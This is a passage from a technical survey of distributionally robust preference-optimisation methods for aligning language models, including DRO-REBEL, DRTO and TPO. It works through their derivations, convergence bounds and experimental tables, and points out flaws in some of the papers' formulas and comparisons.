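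That experiment uses 60 artificial prompts, each with three answers in a cycle that has one slim majority and two large ones. Training at a radius of 0.2 improved the worst-case value at that radius on all 60 prompts and closed 96% of the gap between the ordinary Nash policy and the best possible one. The policy trained at 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one on every prompt when the preferences moved by only 0.05. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues say that reversing a large majority takes a shift of 0.5 or more, which is beyond every training radius. By the KL formula, however, a shift of between 0.14 and 0.51 turns a large majority into a tie, so the larger radii allow shifts that erase some of these majorities.

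The researchers also trained Qwen-1.5B to summarise Reddit posts, using a judge model called PairRM to supply the pairwise probabilities. Three other language models then compared the robust policy's summaries with those from ordinary Nash training. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six combinations of judge and radius, and 49% in the sixth. These judges had no part in training, so the preferences did change between training and evaluation. But the experiment is a weak test of cyclic preferences, because only 1.4% of the triples of summaries formed a cycle under PairRM.

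## Robust policy updates from a learned reward: DRO-REBEL and DRTO

DPO-PRO accounts for uncertainty in preferences while the policy learns from them. Many developers instead fit a reward model first, then train the policy on its own answers, scored by the reward model rather than by annotators. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) put an ambiguity set around the data from this second stage. The robust PPO of Mandal and colleagues did too, but its ambiguity set contained only distributions over prompts.

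### The REBEL update

Sahu and Wells build on REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed as a simpler replacement for PPO. PPO keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. REBEL needs no value function and drops the clipping rule that PPO uses to limit each update.

Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, to each prompt, and the reward model scores both. The next policy should solve

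$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is the RLHF objective with the current policy as the reference and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. As in the derivation of DPO, solving the closed form for the reward and taking the difference between two answers cancels the normalising constant. A language model can't match every reward difference exactly, so REBEL minimises the squared error:

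$$\ell_t(z;\theta) = \left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(a_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(a_2\mid x)}\right] - \Delta r\right)^2, \qquad \Delta r = r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2).$$

The log-odds between the two answers should therefore change by $\eta$ times their difference in score. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a difference of 1.2, the log-odds rise by 0.6 and the odds grow by a factor of 1.8. DPO uses only which answer was preferred, whereas REBEL also uses the size of the score difference. REBEL's loss penalises the policy equally for changing the log-odds too little or too much.

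### What the ball contains

DRO-REBEL replaces the average of this loss with the worst average over a ball of distributions around a nominal one. In each round, the nominal distribution covers prompts, pairs of answers from the current policy, and the difference in reward between the two answers. It contains no human labels, and it changes every round because the policy does.

At the start of a round the policy equals $\pi_t$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss of each pair is $(\Delta r)^2$. The worst-case weights therefore initially favour the pairs with the largest reward differences, whereas KLDPO gives extra weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with an annotator. For three pairs with differences of 0.5, 1 and 3, KL weights at $\tau = 1$ put more than 99.9% of the weight on the third. If the difference of 3 is a mistake, perhaps because the reward model overrates very long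 recipes, the robust update starts by fitting the policy to that mistake.

The KL and Wasserstein versions, KL-REBEL and W-REBEL, reuse the approximations from KLDPO and WDPO. In W-REBEL, the gradient penalty multiplies each squared error by $1 + 4\rho_o s^2$, where $s$ is the slope of the fitted reward difference.

In principle a Wasserstein ball could also change $\Delta r$ itself, which would represent users with other preferences. Allowing only this change has no effect on the policy. If $e_i$ is the error on pair $i$ and the ground cost is the change in reward difference, the worst-case loss for order 2 is

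$$\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2}\;+\;\rho\right)^2.$$

This rises with the ordinary mean squared error, so the policy that minimises it is the one ordinary REBEL would find, whatever the radius. The reward model may have overrated or underrated an answer, and the squared loss treats both errors alike, so the estimated difference remains the best target.

### The chi-square dual

A chi-square ball over $n$ pairs allows weights $w_i/n$ with $w_i \ge 0$, an average $w_i$ of 1 and an average $w_i^2$ of at most $1+\rho$. Let $u$ be the multiplier for the second condition. For a fixed $u$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest possible average of $w_i(\ell_i - u)$, which leaves a minimisation over one number:

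$$\max_{Q\,:\,\chi^2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_u \left\{u + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (\ell_i-u)_+^2}\right\}.$$

Here $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. At the minimum, each pair's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds $u$, and pairs with losses below $u$ get no weight. The solutions for losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0 are as follows.

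| Radius | Best $u$ | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.49 | 0.17, 0.21, 0.24, 0.38 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.08, 0.15, 0.23, 0.54 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.22, 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0, 0, 0.15, 0.85 | 1.81 |

If every pair keeps some weight, the worst-case loss equals the mean plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation. For this batch, that holds up to a radius of about 1.07.

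Sahu and Wells print the factor as $\sqrt{2\rho}$ instead of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. Their proof defines chi-square with a coefficient of one half, for which the correct factor is $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$. With the printed factor, the expression has no minimum when $\rho$ is below one half, because it keeps falling as $u$ becomes more negative. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), a source for their duality result, gives a search interval for $u$ that is finite only if the factor exceeds 1.

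The error could affect the experiments, because the code minimises the printed expression over a finite list of candidates, which includes the individual losses and some boundary points. For any radius below one half, it would choose the lowest candidate. If that is the lowest loss in the batch, the four pairs get relative weights of 0, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.68, as they would in a ball of radius 1.07. The radius then only scales the gradient, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels that scaling. $\chi^2$-REBEL gives the best results in the paper, so it would be useful to know how it performs with the correct formula.

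### A faster rate, with conditions

In the theorems for KLDPO and WDPO, the parameter error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Sahu and Wells first prove the same rate for all three versions of DRO-REBEL. Their bounds hold for all parameters at once, which closes the gap in the proofs of Xu and colleagues but makes the bounds depend explicitly on the number of features $d$.

For the Wasserstein and KL versions, they then prove that the squared error is of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The error itself therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, the rate of ordinary DPO. They also claim this rate for WDPO and KLDPO in the introduction, but they do not prove it, and later call it a conjecture that depends on checking the curvature and covering conditions for the DPO loss. The fast rate for the chi-square version is also a conjecture.

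The squared loss makes the analysis easier. For a log-linear policy, the log-ratio difference is linear in the parameters, so each round is a least-squares regression whose curvature doesn't depend on the parameters. The curvature of the DPO loss, by contrast, falls exponentially as margins grow. The Wasserstein proof also bounds the sampling error of the gradient instead of the loss. As in the dual for WDPO, fixing the dual variable $\lambda$ separates the pairs, so the gradient is an average over independent pairs. The proof then only has to control $\lambda$ as well.

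The assumptions are strong. The reward must be linear in known features, and so must the policy's log-probabilities, apart from their normalising constant. The coverage assumption of the KLDPO theorem must hold in every round, which is harder to ensure here because the policy generates the answers, and they may become more alike as it improves. The Wasserstein theorem adds regularity conditions on how the gradient varies with the dual variable, and the KL theorem needs bounds on the temperature and some noise in the rewards.

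The KL bound has the same kind of exponential constant as the KLDPO theorem, but with a much higher limit on the loss. With parameters of length at most 1 and $\eta = 0.01$, the value used in one experiment, that limit is about 640,000. At a temperature of 1, no dataset could be large enough to offset the exponential of that number. The Wasserstein constant is much smaller because a factor of $\eta^2$ cancels most of the loss limit.

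In the theorems for KLDPO and WDPO, $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons, which are expensive when people supply them. In DRO-REBEL, $n$ is the number of pairs generated in one round, and a developer can get more by running the policy and reward model for longer. The faster rate does not reduce the number of human comparisons needed to train the reward model.

### DRO-REBEL in experiments

Sahu and Wells repeat Xu and colleagues' emotion experiment, training each method for 40 rounds of 64 pairs. In the plotted results, DPO and ordinary REBEL lose reward as the mixture of anger and fear moves away from the training value. WDPO and KLDPO do somewhat better, and $\chi^2$-REBEL is the most stable.

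The comparison with DPO is uneven because REBEL is trained on the exact difference in reward, while DPO is trained on a random label drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the better answer has at most a 73% chance of being labelled as preferred, and a 62% chance when the rewards differ by 0.5.

With a step size of $\eta = 0.01$ and reward differences of at most 1, an exact REBEL update changes the odds between two answers by at most about 1%. Over 40 rounds of exact updates, the odds could change by a factor of at most 1.5, and the average training reward could rise by at most 0.1. A larger improvement would mean that the optimiser overshot its regression targets. Otherwise, the policies may have been stable because they changed very little.

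On ArmoRM's objectives, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 128 test prompts, the robust REBEL methods again lead on objectives absent from training. The results appear only as charts. For the third experiment, which has numerical results, Sahu and Wells trained two Llama models on preference pairs built the same way as in Xu and colleagues' leaderboard experiment, and tested them on Anthropic HH. They count a test pair as a win if the policy's margin on it is positive.

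| Method | Wins (%), 1B model | Wins (%), 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| W-REBEL | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| $\chi^2$-REBEL | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

Every robust method beats its ordinary counterpart on both models. The largest gain over REBEL is 3.5 points, a little under twice the combined error if the ± values are standard errors. Ordinary REBEL scores slightly below KLDPO on both models, although Sahu and Wells write that all REBEL variants beat all DPO variants.

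The scores are surprisingly high for models that never trained on this dataset. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, DPO trained directly on Anthropic HH reached 64% by essentially the same measure, although with an older model. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as Fujisawa and colleagues estimate, a policy that always ranked the better reply first would score about 75%. The appendix also describes setting aside a small test set and training on the rest, which seems to conflict with the main text's claim that no Anthropic HH data entered training. Until this is resolved, the table is weak evidence of robustness to a new dataset.

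### DRTO: weights on parts of an answer

Jin and colleagues apply the ball to smaller units. They start from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that rewards every token instead of only the last. The token reward comes mainly from a policy trained with DPO, and is higher when that policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference policy does. A reward model adds a score at the last token, and a penalty discourages moving away from the reference.

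Their method, Distributionally Robust Token Optimization (DRTO), cuts each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens. It places the cuts where the policy gave the chosen token a probability below 5%, since such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. The loss of a span is the mean PPO loss of its tokens. In a batch of $n$ answers, where answer $i$ has $S_i$ spans, the nominal distribution gives each of those spans a weight of

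$$\hat P(i,s) = \frac{1}{n\,S_i},$$

so every answer has the same total weight, whatever its length.

The KL version solves for the temperature that matches a radius of 0.01 in each batch, a step that KLDPO and KL-REBEL skip. The chi-square version, with a radius of 0.1, minimises the mean span loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation. Both adjustments are mild, giving a span whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean about 15% more weight than an average span under KL and 32% more under chi-square. The chi-square formula can also give negative weights to spans whose loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. This may happen, since a batch contains up to 2,048 spans, and the update would then raise the loss on some of the policy's best spans.

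Unlike a high DPO loss, a high PPO loss at the first update on a batch means that a span earned less reward than the value function predicted, because the loss is minus the span's average advantage. DRTO therefore learns somewhat more from these spans than from those that earned more than predicted. This may be a good way to train, but limiting the worst-case PPO loss doesn't limit the number of wrong answers, since advantages only measure reward relative to predictions.

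The span weights also correspond only loosely to a change in users or prompts. If storage questions became more common, every span in their answers would gain weight by the same factor. The ball contains shifts of this kind, but most of its distributions raise the weight of one part of an answer and lower that of another, which no change in the mix of prompts could cause. The radii also allow a topic to grow from 20% of prompts to only about 26% under KL or 33% under chi-square, so the rise to 40% in December lies outside both balls.

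### DRTO on mathematics and code

For mathematics, Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct. They tested it on GSM8K (primary-school word problems), GSM8K with a request to reason step by step, a Spanish translation of GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K | Step by step | Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
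|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.2 | 75.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| DRTO, KL | 77.3 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| DRTO, chi-square | 78.7 | 79.5 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |

Both versions of DRTO match or beat RTO on all five tests. But the chi-square version gains most on GSM8K, which Jin and colleagues describe as the closest to the training data, and only 0.8 points on the Spanish problems. A method that protects against shift should gain more on tests further from the training data. No reweighting of English examples can produce a Spanish one, so the ball gives no guarantee on the Spanish problems. The one-point gain on GPQA is probably a difference of two questions, because the scores are consistent with a 198-question test. All results come from a single training run per method.

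The DRTO runs differed from the RTO run in two other settings. They collected 512 answers at a time instead of 256, and their initial KL coefficient was half as large, which lets the policy move further from the reference. In ablations, Jin and colleagues trained versions that weight whole answers instead of spans, and versions that replace RTO's token rewards with PPO's ordinary reward. All six robust runs scored between 76.8% and 78.7% on GSM8K, compared with 73.2% for both RTO and PPO. The gain hardly depends on the ball, the spans or the token rewards, so it may come from settings that the robust runs share. On MATH-500, the two robust versions of PPO scored 14.2% and 15.8%, below ordinary PPO's 17.0%. An RTO run with DRTO's settings would show how much of the gain comes from the reweighting.

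When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, the advantage disappeared, with 80.2% for RTO, 80.1% for the KL version and 79.8% for chi-square.

The coding experiment used Qwen3-8B and 5,000 programming prompts. "Supervised" means fine-tuning on worked examples without any reward.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.8 | 69.4 | 40.5 |
| RTO | 87.8 | 60.6 | 37.8 |
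| DRTO, KL | 85.4 | 70.2 | 40.5 |
| DRTO, chi-square | 88.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |

DRTO beats RTO by more than eight points on MBPP, but most of that gain only returns the model to the level of supervised training. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that RTO was not a uniformly strong baseline here. Like KLDPO on the leaderboard, DRTO seems to have prevented a loss of ability more than it added new ability. It increased total training time by only about 16%.

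### A reward that is wrong throughout the ball

Suppose the cooking assistant's reward model learned from American comparisons and scores every recipe in cups one point above the same recipe in grams. The policy now trains for German cooks. In every such pair in the batch, the recipe in cups has the higher reward, so the policy learns to prefer cups however the pairs are reweighted. A larger radius may change how fast it learns this preference, but cannot reverse the preference.

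Sahu and Wells exclude this case by assumption. They allow noise in the observed reward difference but require it to average to zero for each prompt and pair of answers. A trained reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so its error on a pair doesn't average out. DRTO has this weakness in both the reward model and the DPO policy behind the token rewards, since both can carry the original annotators' bias.

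KLDPO has an advantage here because it trains on the comparisons themselves. If a few German cooks contributed some, KLDPO can give their labels more weight. A method that uses a learned reward receives only a score, which already combines their judgements with the American ones. A developer using such a method therefore has to protect the minority when training the reward model, or represent uncertainty about the reward directly.

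*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* minimises the policy's worst-case regret over reward functions near the estimated one. Regret is the reward the policy loses compared with the best policy for the same reward function. Standard DRO would maximise the worst-case reward, which the paper describes as too pessimistic. Using regret also avoids a problem with robust PPO, where arbitrary score levels affect which prompts count as the worst. Lowering the scores of all the answers to a prompt by the same amount reduces the policy's reward but leaves its regret unchanged.

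## TPO: separate balls for groups, prompts and labels

A developer who knows which group supplied each comparison can protect small groups directly. The usual method is Group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied in large neural networks. It treats the data as a mixture of $K$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$ and lets only their shares $\omega$ vary:

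$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\omega}\; \sum_{g=1}^K \omega_g\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \;=\; \min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The two sides are equal because the average is linear in the shares, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Each pair keeps its share of the weight within its group. A single misclick therefore gains extra weight only if its whole group has a high loss, whereas under KLDPO it gains weight on its own. However, the developer needs a group label for every training example.

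### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this objective to DPO. They also include the group in the prompt, for example as a line naming the user's country. So the policy needs group labels when it is used as well as during training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' method needs them only during training.

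The line of text matters a lot when groups disagree. Suppose again that 90% of American cooks and 30% of German cooks prefer the recipe in cups. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the worst-group loss is lowest when the policy gives cups a probability of one half, whether Germans make up 5% of the data or 50%. If the prompt names the country, the policy can learn 90% for Americans and 30% for Germans, with no trade-off between them. The group weights then matter only because a real model has limited capacity, data and training time.

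At each step, the algorithm draws one pair, raises the weight of its group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and multiplies the gradient by the new weight. Both operations correct for group size. The weights carry over from step to step, so a group whose loss stays high gains increasing influence. For a log-linear policy, the number of steps (one pair each) needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-group loss grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Mandal and colleagues, whose method recomputes the weights in every batch, prove a slower rate.

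Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss version of the method on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and answers from people in many countries. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The most popular option in a country was the preferred answer, and a random other option was the rejected one. Over five runs, the method improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries, though the results appear only as charts. The two countries that gained weight were those on which the model did worst at the start. If the group numbers follow the order in the text, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting groups by the inverse of their size would have given it the least weight. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers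 little when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

Group DRO can also fail when a model fits every training example, because no group has any loss left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, less than 1% of which showed blond men. With both ordinary training and Group DRO, the networks fitted every training example and reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on parameter size, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Stopping early had a similar effect. A DPO policy can also drive the loss on recorded labels towards zero, so group weights probably help only in short or heavily regularised runs.

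### Three nested maximisations

Group DRO holds everything within a group fixed. It covers a rise in the number of German users, but not a change in what they ask or prefer. Jian and Yang add a ball for each of these changes in TPO, which stands for "tri-level" preference optimisation. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\omega\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(\omega,\alpha)\le\rho_G} \sum_{g} \omega_g \max_{Q_g^X} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_g^X,\,(y_1,y_2)}\Big[\max_{Q_g^S}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q_g^S}\big[\ell(s\,m_\theta)\big]\Big],$$

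where $\alpha$ holds the group shares in the training data and $m_\theta$ is the margin of the first answer over the second. The innermost maximisation chooses label probabilities within a radius $\rho_S$, the next chooses prompts within a radius $\rho_X$, and the outermost chooses group shares within a radius $\rho_G$. The answer pairs for a given prompt don't change. All three distances are Wasserstein distances with different ground costs, and the one for groups equals total variation.

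### The label ball and label smoothing

Order each pair so that the first answer is the recorded favourite. Flipping a label costs 1, so a ball of radius $\rho_S$ allows the opposite label a probability $\varepsilon$ of up to $\rho_S$. As with DPO-PRO, the expected loss is the loss for the recorded label plus a multiple of the margin, $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$. If the policy ranks the pair as recorded, $m$ is positive and the worst choice is $\varepsilon = \rho_S$. If it ranks the pair the other way, flipping the label would lower the loss, so the worst choice is $\varepsilon = 0$. The robust loss is therefore

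$$\ell(m) + \rho_S \max\{0, m\}.$$

TPO's label ball affects hard labels, unlike DPO-PRO's chi-square ball. With two answers, it gives exactly the same loss as the total-variation ball that Wu, Qian and colleagues place around rankings.

It is also nearly the same as label smoothing, an older technique that trains a classifier on softened labels, such as 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. The DPO version is known as conservative DPO, and its loss is $(1-\rho_S)\,\ell(m) + \rho_S\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \rho_S m$. For pairs that the policy ranks as recorded, the two losses are identical. Setting the slope to zero gives $\sigma(m) = 1-\rho_S$, so the best margin for both is

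$$m^\star = \log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S},$$

which is about 2.2 at $\rho_S = 0.1$. Under plain DPO the best margin for a single hard label is infinite. If $\rho_S$ is one half or more, the best margin under TPO is zero, whereas label smoothing with a value above one half would teach the opposite label.

The losses differ for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up in the batch of four pairs, with $\rho_S = 0.1$.

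| Pair | Margin | DPO | TPO's label ball | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.10 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −1.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Pair 1's margin has passed the best value, so the loss now reduces it slightly. Pair 4, which may be a misclick, keeps its full influence while pair 2's weakens, so pair 4 now has 3.8 times the influence of pair 2, up from 2.6 times.

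When many people judge the same two recipes and a share $\eta$ of them choose cups, the policy trained with the label ball learns to prefer cups with probability $\eta(1-\rho_S)$ or one half, whichever is higher. At $\rho_S = 0.1$, a majority of 95% becomes 85.5%, and a majority of 55% becomes an even split. TPO adds a multiple of the margin to the loss, whereas rDPO's correction subtracts one. TPO assumes that the recorded labels correctly reflect the annotators' preferences and that future users will disagree with some of those labels.

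### The prompt ball

For prompts, Jian and Yang use half the squared distance between embeddings as the ground cost, and give any change to the answers an infinite cost. As in WDPO, duality turns the ball into a separate search around each recorded example. If $h$ is the prompt's embedding, the loss of a pair becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell\big(m(h+\delta)\big) + \rho_S\max\{0,\,m(h+\delta)\} - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big],$$

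where the developer fixes the price $\gamma$ by hand. WDPO approximates the result of such a search with a gradient penalty. TPO changes the embedding, then trains on the changed version, a technique known as adversarial training. The change applies only to the prompt's tokens, and both the policy and the reference policy receive it. For most pairs, the worst $\delta$ lowers the margin. Where the margin is already above $m^\star$, as for pair 1, a small change does more harm by raising it.

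The code also limits the length of $\delta$ to $\sqrt{2\rho_X}$, which lies between 0.014 and 0.14 for the radii that Jian and Yang tried. In the main experiment, it takes a single gradient step from $\delta = 0$ with a step size of 0.001. The penalty has zero slope there, so $\gamma$ does not affect the step. The limit matters only if the slope of the loss exceeds 14 at the smallest radius, or 141 at the largest. For smaller slopes, the step size determines how robust the model becomes, and the radius has no effect. This fits Jian and Yang's sensitivity test, in which accuracy rises with $\rho_X$ from very small values and then quickly levels off.

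In real prompts, the closest match to such a change is probably a synonym or a small change of wording, if words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Even then, as in WDPO, the changed vectors usually don't correspond to any token. Jian and Yang concede that the method may not capture every kind of variation in prompts, and suggest substituting tokens or paraphrasing the text instead.

The cooking assistant's December shift, in which storage questions rise from 20% to 40% of prompts, shows a larger gap. To represent it, the ball would have to turn recipe examples into storage examples, but changing the answers has infinite transport cost. The ball can only move a recipe prompt towards a storage question while keeping the two recipes as its answers. The general objective would pair a new prompt with new answers, but the version in the code doesn't. TPO can therefore represent a change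 in the mix of topics only through its group ball, and only if the developer has made storage questions a separate group.

### The group ball

The group ball limits how much weight can move between groups. With $\rho_G = 0.1$, a German group with 5% of the data can receive up to 15% of the weight. The algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses, as in the method of Ramesh and colleagues, then moves the weights back to the nearest point in the ball. It becomes full Group DRO only when the radius is very large.

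Ramesh and colleagues propose a similar compromise for cases where the worst-group objective is too cautious. They give the worst-group loss a weight of $\chi$ and a fixed average over groups a weight of $1-\chi$. This lets the group shares move by at most $\chi$ in total variation, so their objective is no more cautious than the worst case over a total-variation ball of radius $\chi$ around the fixed average's group weights.

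### Why separate choices make the problem solvable

Under KLDPO's single ball, a change in labels leaves less room for a change in prompts, so finding the worst distribution means balancing one against the other. TPO's set is rectangular, so any permitted choice of labels can be combined with any permitted choice of prompts and group shares. This lets the inner maximisation be solved in steps. The first step finds the worst labels for a given prompt and answer pair, which depend on nothing else and are given by a formula. The next step uses this formula to search for the worst prompt, which requires only gradients, and the last step finds the worst group shares.

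With separate balls, TPO assumes that every shift can be at its worst at the same time. At $\rho_S = 0.1$, the worst case has one user in ten disagreeing with every label the policy has learned, while the prompts move in the most harmful direction and the worst group grows. Real shifts are usually more selective. For example, new users in Germany would bring German prompts and a preference for grams, but American cooks would still choose cups. The rectangular set includes this combination if each part is within its radius, but it also includes many implausible ones, so its worst-case loss may be much higher than the loss under any realistic shift.

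### Convergence and the smallest group

Jian and Yang prove that, for a log-linear policy with $d$ features, the distance between the parameters fitted to the data and those that unlimited data would give is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{d}{n_{\min}}\right)^{1/4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group. The exponent is the same as for KLDPO and WDPO. The bound holds for all parameters at once, which avoids the gap in the proofs of Xu and colleagues, and it has no constant that explodes at low temperatures. It applies to the objective with $\gamma$ fixed and an exact search over $\delta$. It also requires the answer pairs to cover every feature under all permitted group shares and worst-case prompts.

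With 10,000 pairs and a smallest group of 300, the bound has the same rate as for a dataset of 300 pairs, and it is about 2.4 times what it would be if $n_{\min}$ were 10,000. More data from the larger groups doesn't improve it. The proof contains a less pessimistic version, which averages over the groups, weighted by the worst permitted shares. For the six groups in the main experiment and $\rho_G = 0.2$, that version is about a quarter lower.

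Sagawa and colleagues saw the same problem with small groups in their experiments. On a set of bird photographs with 56 examples in the smallest group, accuracy on that group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. They added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which gives small groups extra weight, and worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. TPO has no such term when its prompt radius and price are the same for every group.

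### Four shifts in short emotional texts

The main experiment adapts the emotion experiment of Xu and colleagues. Jian and Yang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on short English social media posts and sampled eight continuations for each prompt. The preferred continuation had the highest score on a mixture of 20% anger and 80% fear, and the rejected one had the lowest. They then clustered the examples into six groups by the embeddings of their prompts and continuations. Each group contains similar texts, and the same labelling rule applies to all six, so the groups don't represent people with different preferences.

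The models trained on groups with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%. There were four shifted test sets:

- For the group shift, all six groups have equal shares.
- For the prompt shift, a synonym replaces at most one word per prompt, from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- For the label shift, the mixture changes to 80% anger and 20% fear.
- The last set combines all three.

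Jian and Yang compared TPO with DPO, Dr. DPO and WDPO, and with versions of TPO that use only one of the three balls. They did not run KLDPO. The group-only version stands in for Ramesh and colleagues' method, but it limits how far the group shares can move. The tables show the percentage of pairs that each policy ranks correctly, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the accuracy on the worst group when all three shifts occur.

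| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No shift | Group | Prompt | Label | All three | All three, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group ball only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt ball only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
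| TPO, label ball only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

| Llama-3.2-1B | No shift | Group | Prompt | Label | All three | All three, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| WDPO | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| TPO, group ball only | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 82.9 |
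| TPO, prompt ball only | 89.8 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| TPO, label ball only | 89.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 82.6 |
| TPO | 90.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 83.2 |

TPO has the highest average accuracy in every column. With Qwen, its lead over DPO under all three shifts is 2.7 points, nearly four standard errors. Jian and Yang later added two larger models, and TPO's gains over DPO on these models show how much its advantage depends on a shift.

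| Gain of TPO over DPO, in points | No shift | Group | Prompt | Label | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The Qwen models gain more from TPO when the data shift, as expected of a robust method. The Llama models gain about as much, or more, when the data don't shift, so for them TPO seems simply to be a better way to train. Tuning may have helped, because Jian and Yang tried 640 combinations of settings for TPO and picked the best by average accuracy on unshifted validation data. DPO has none of these settings to tune.

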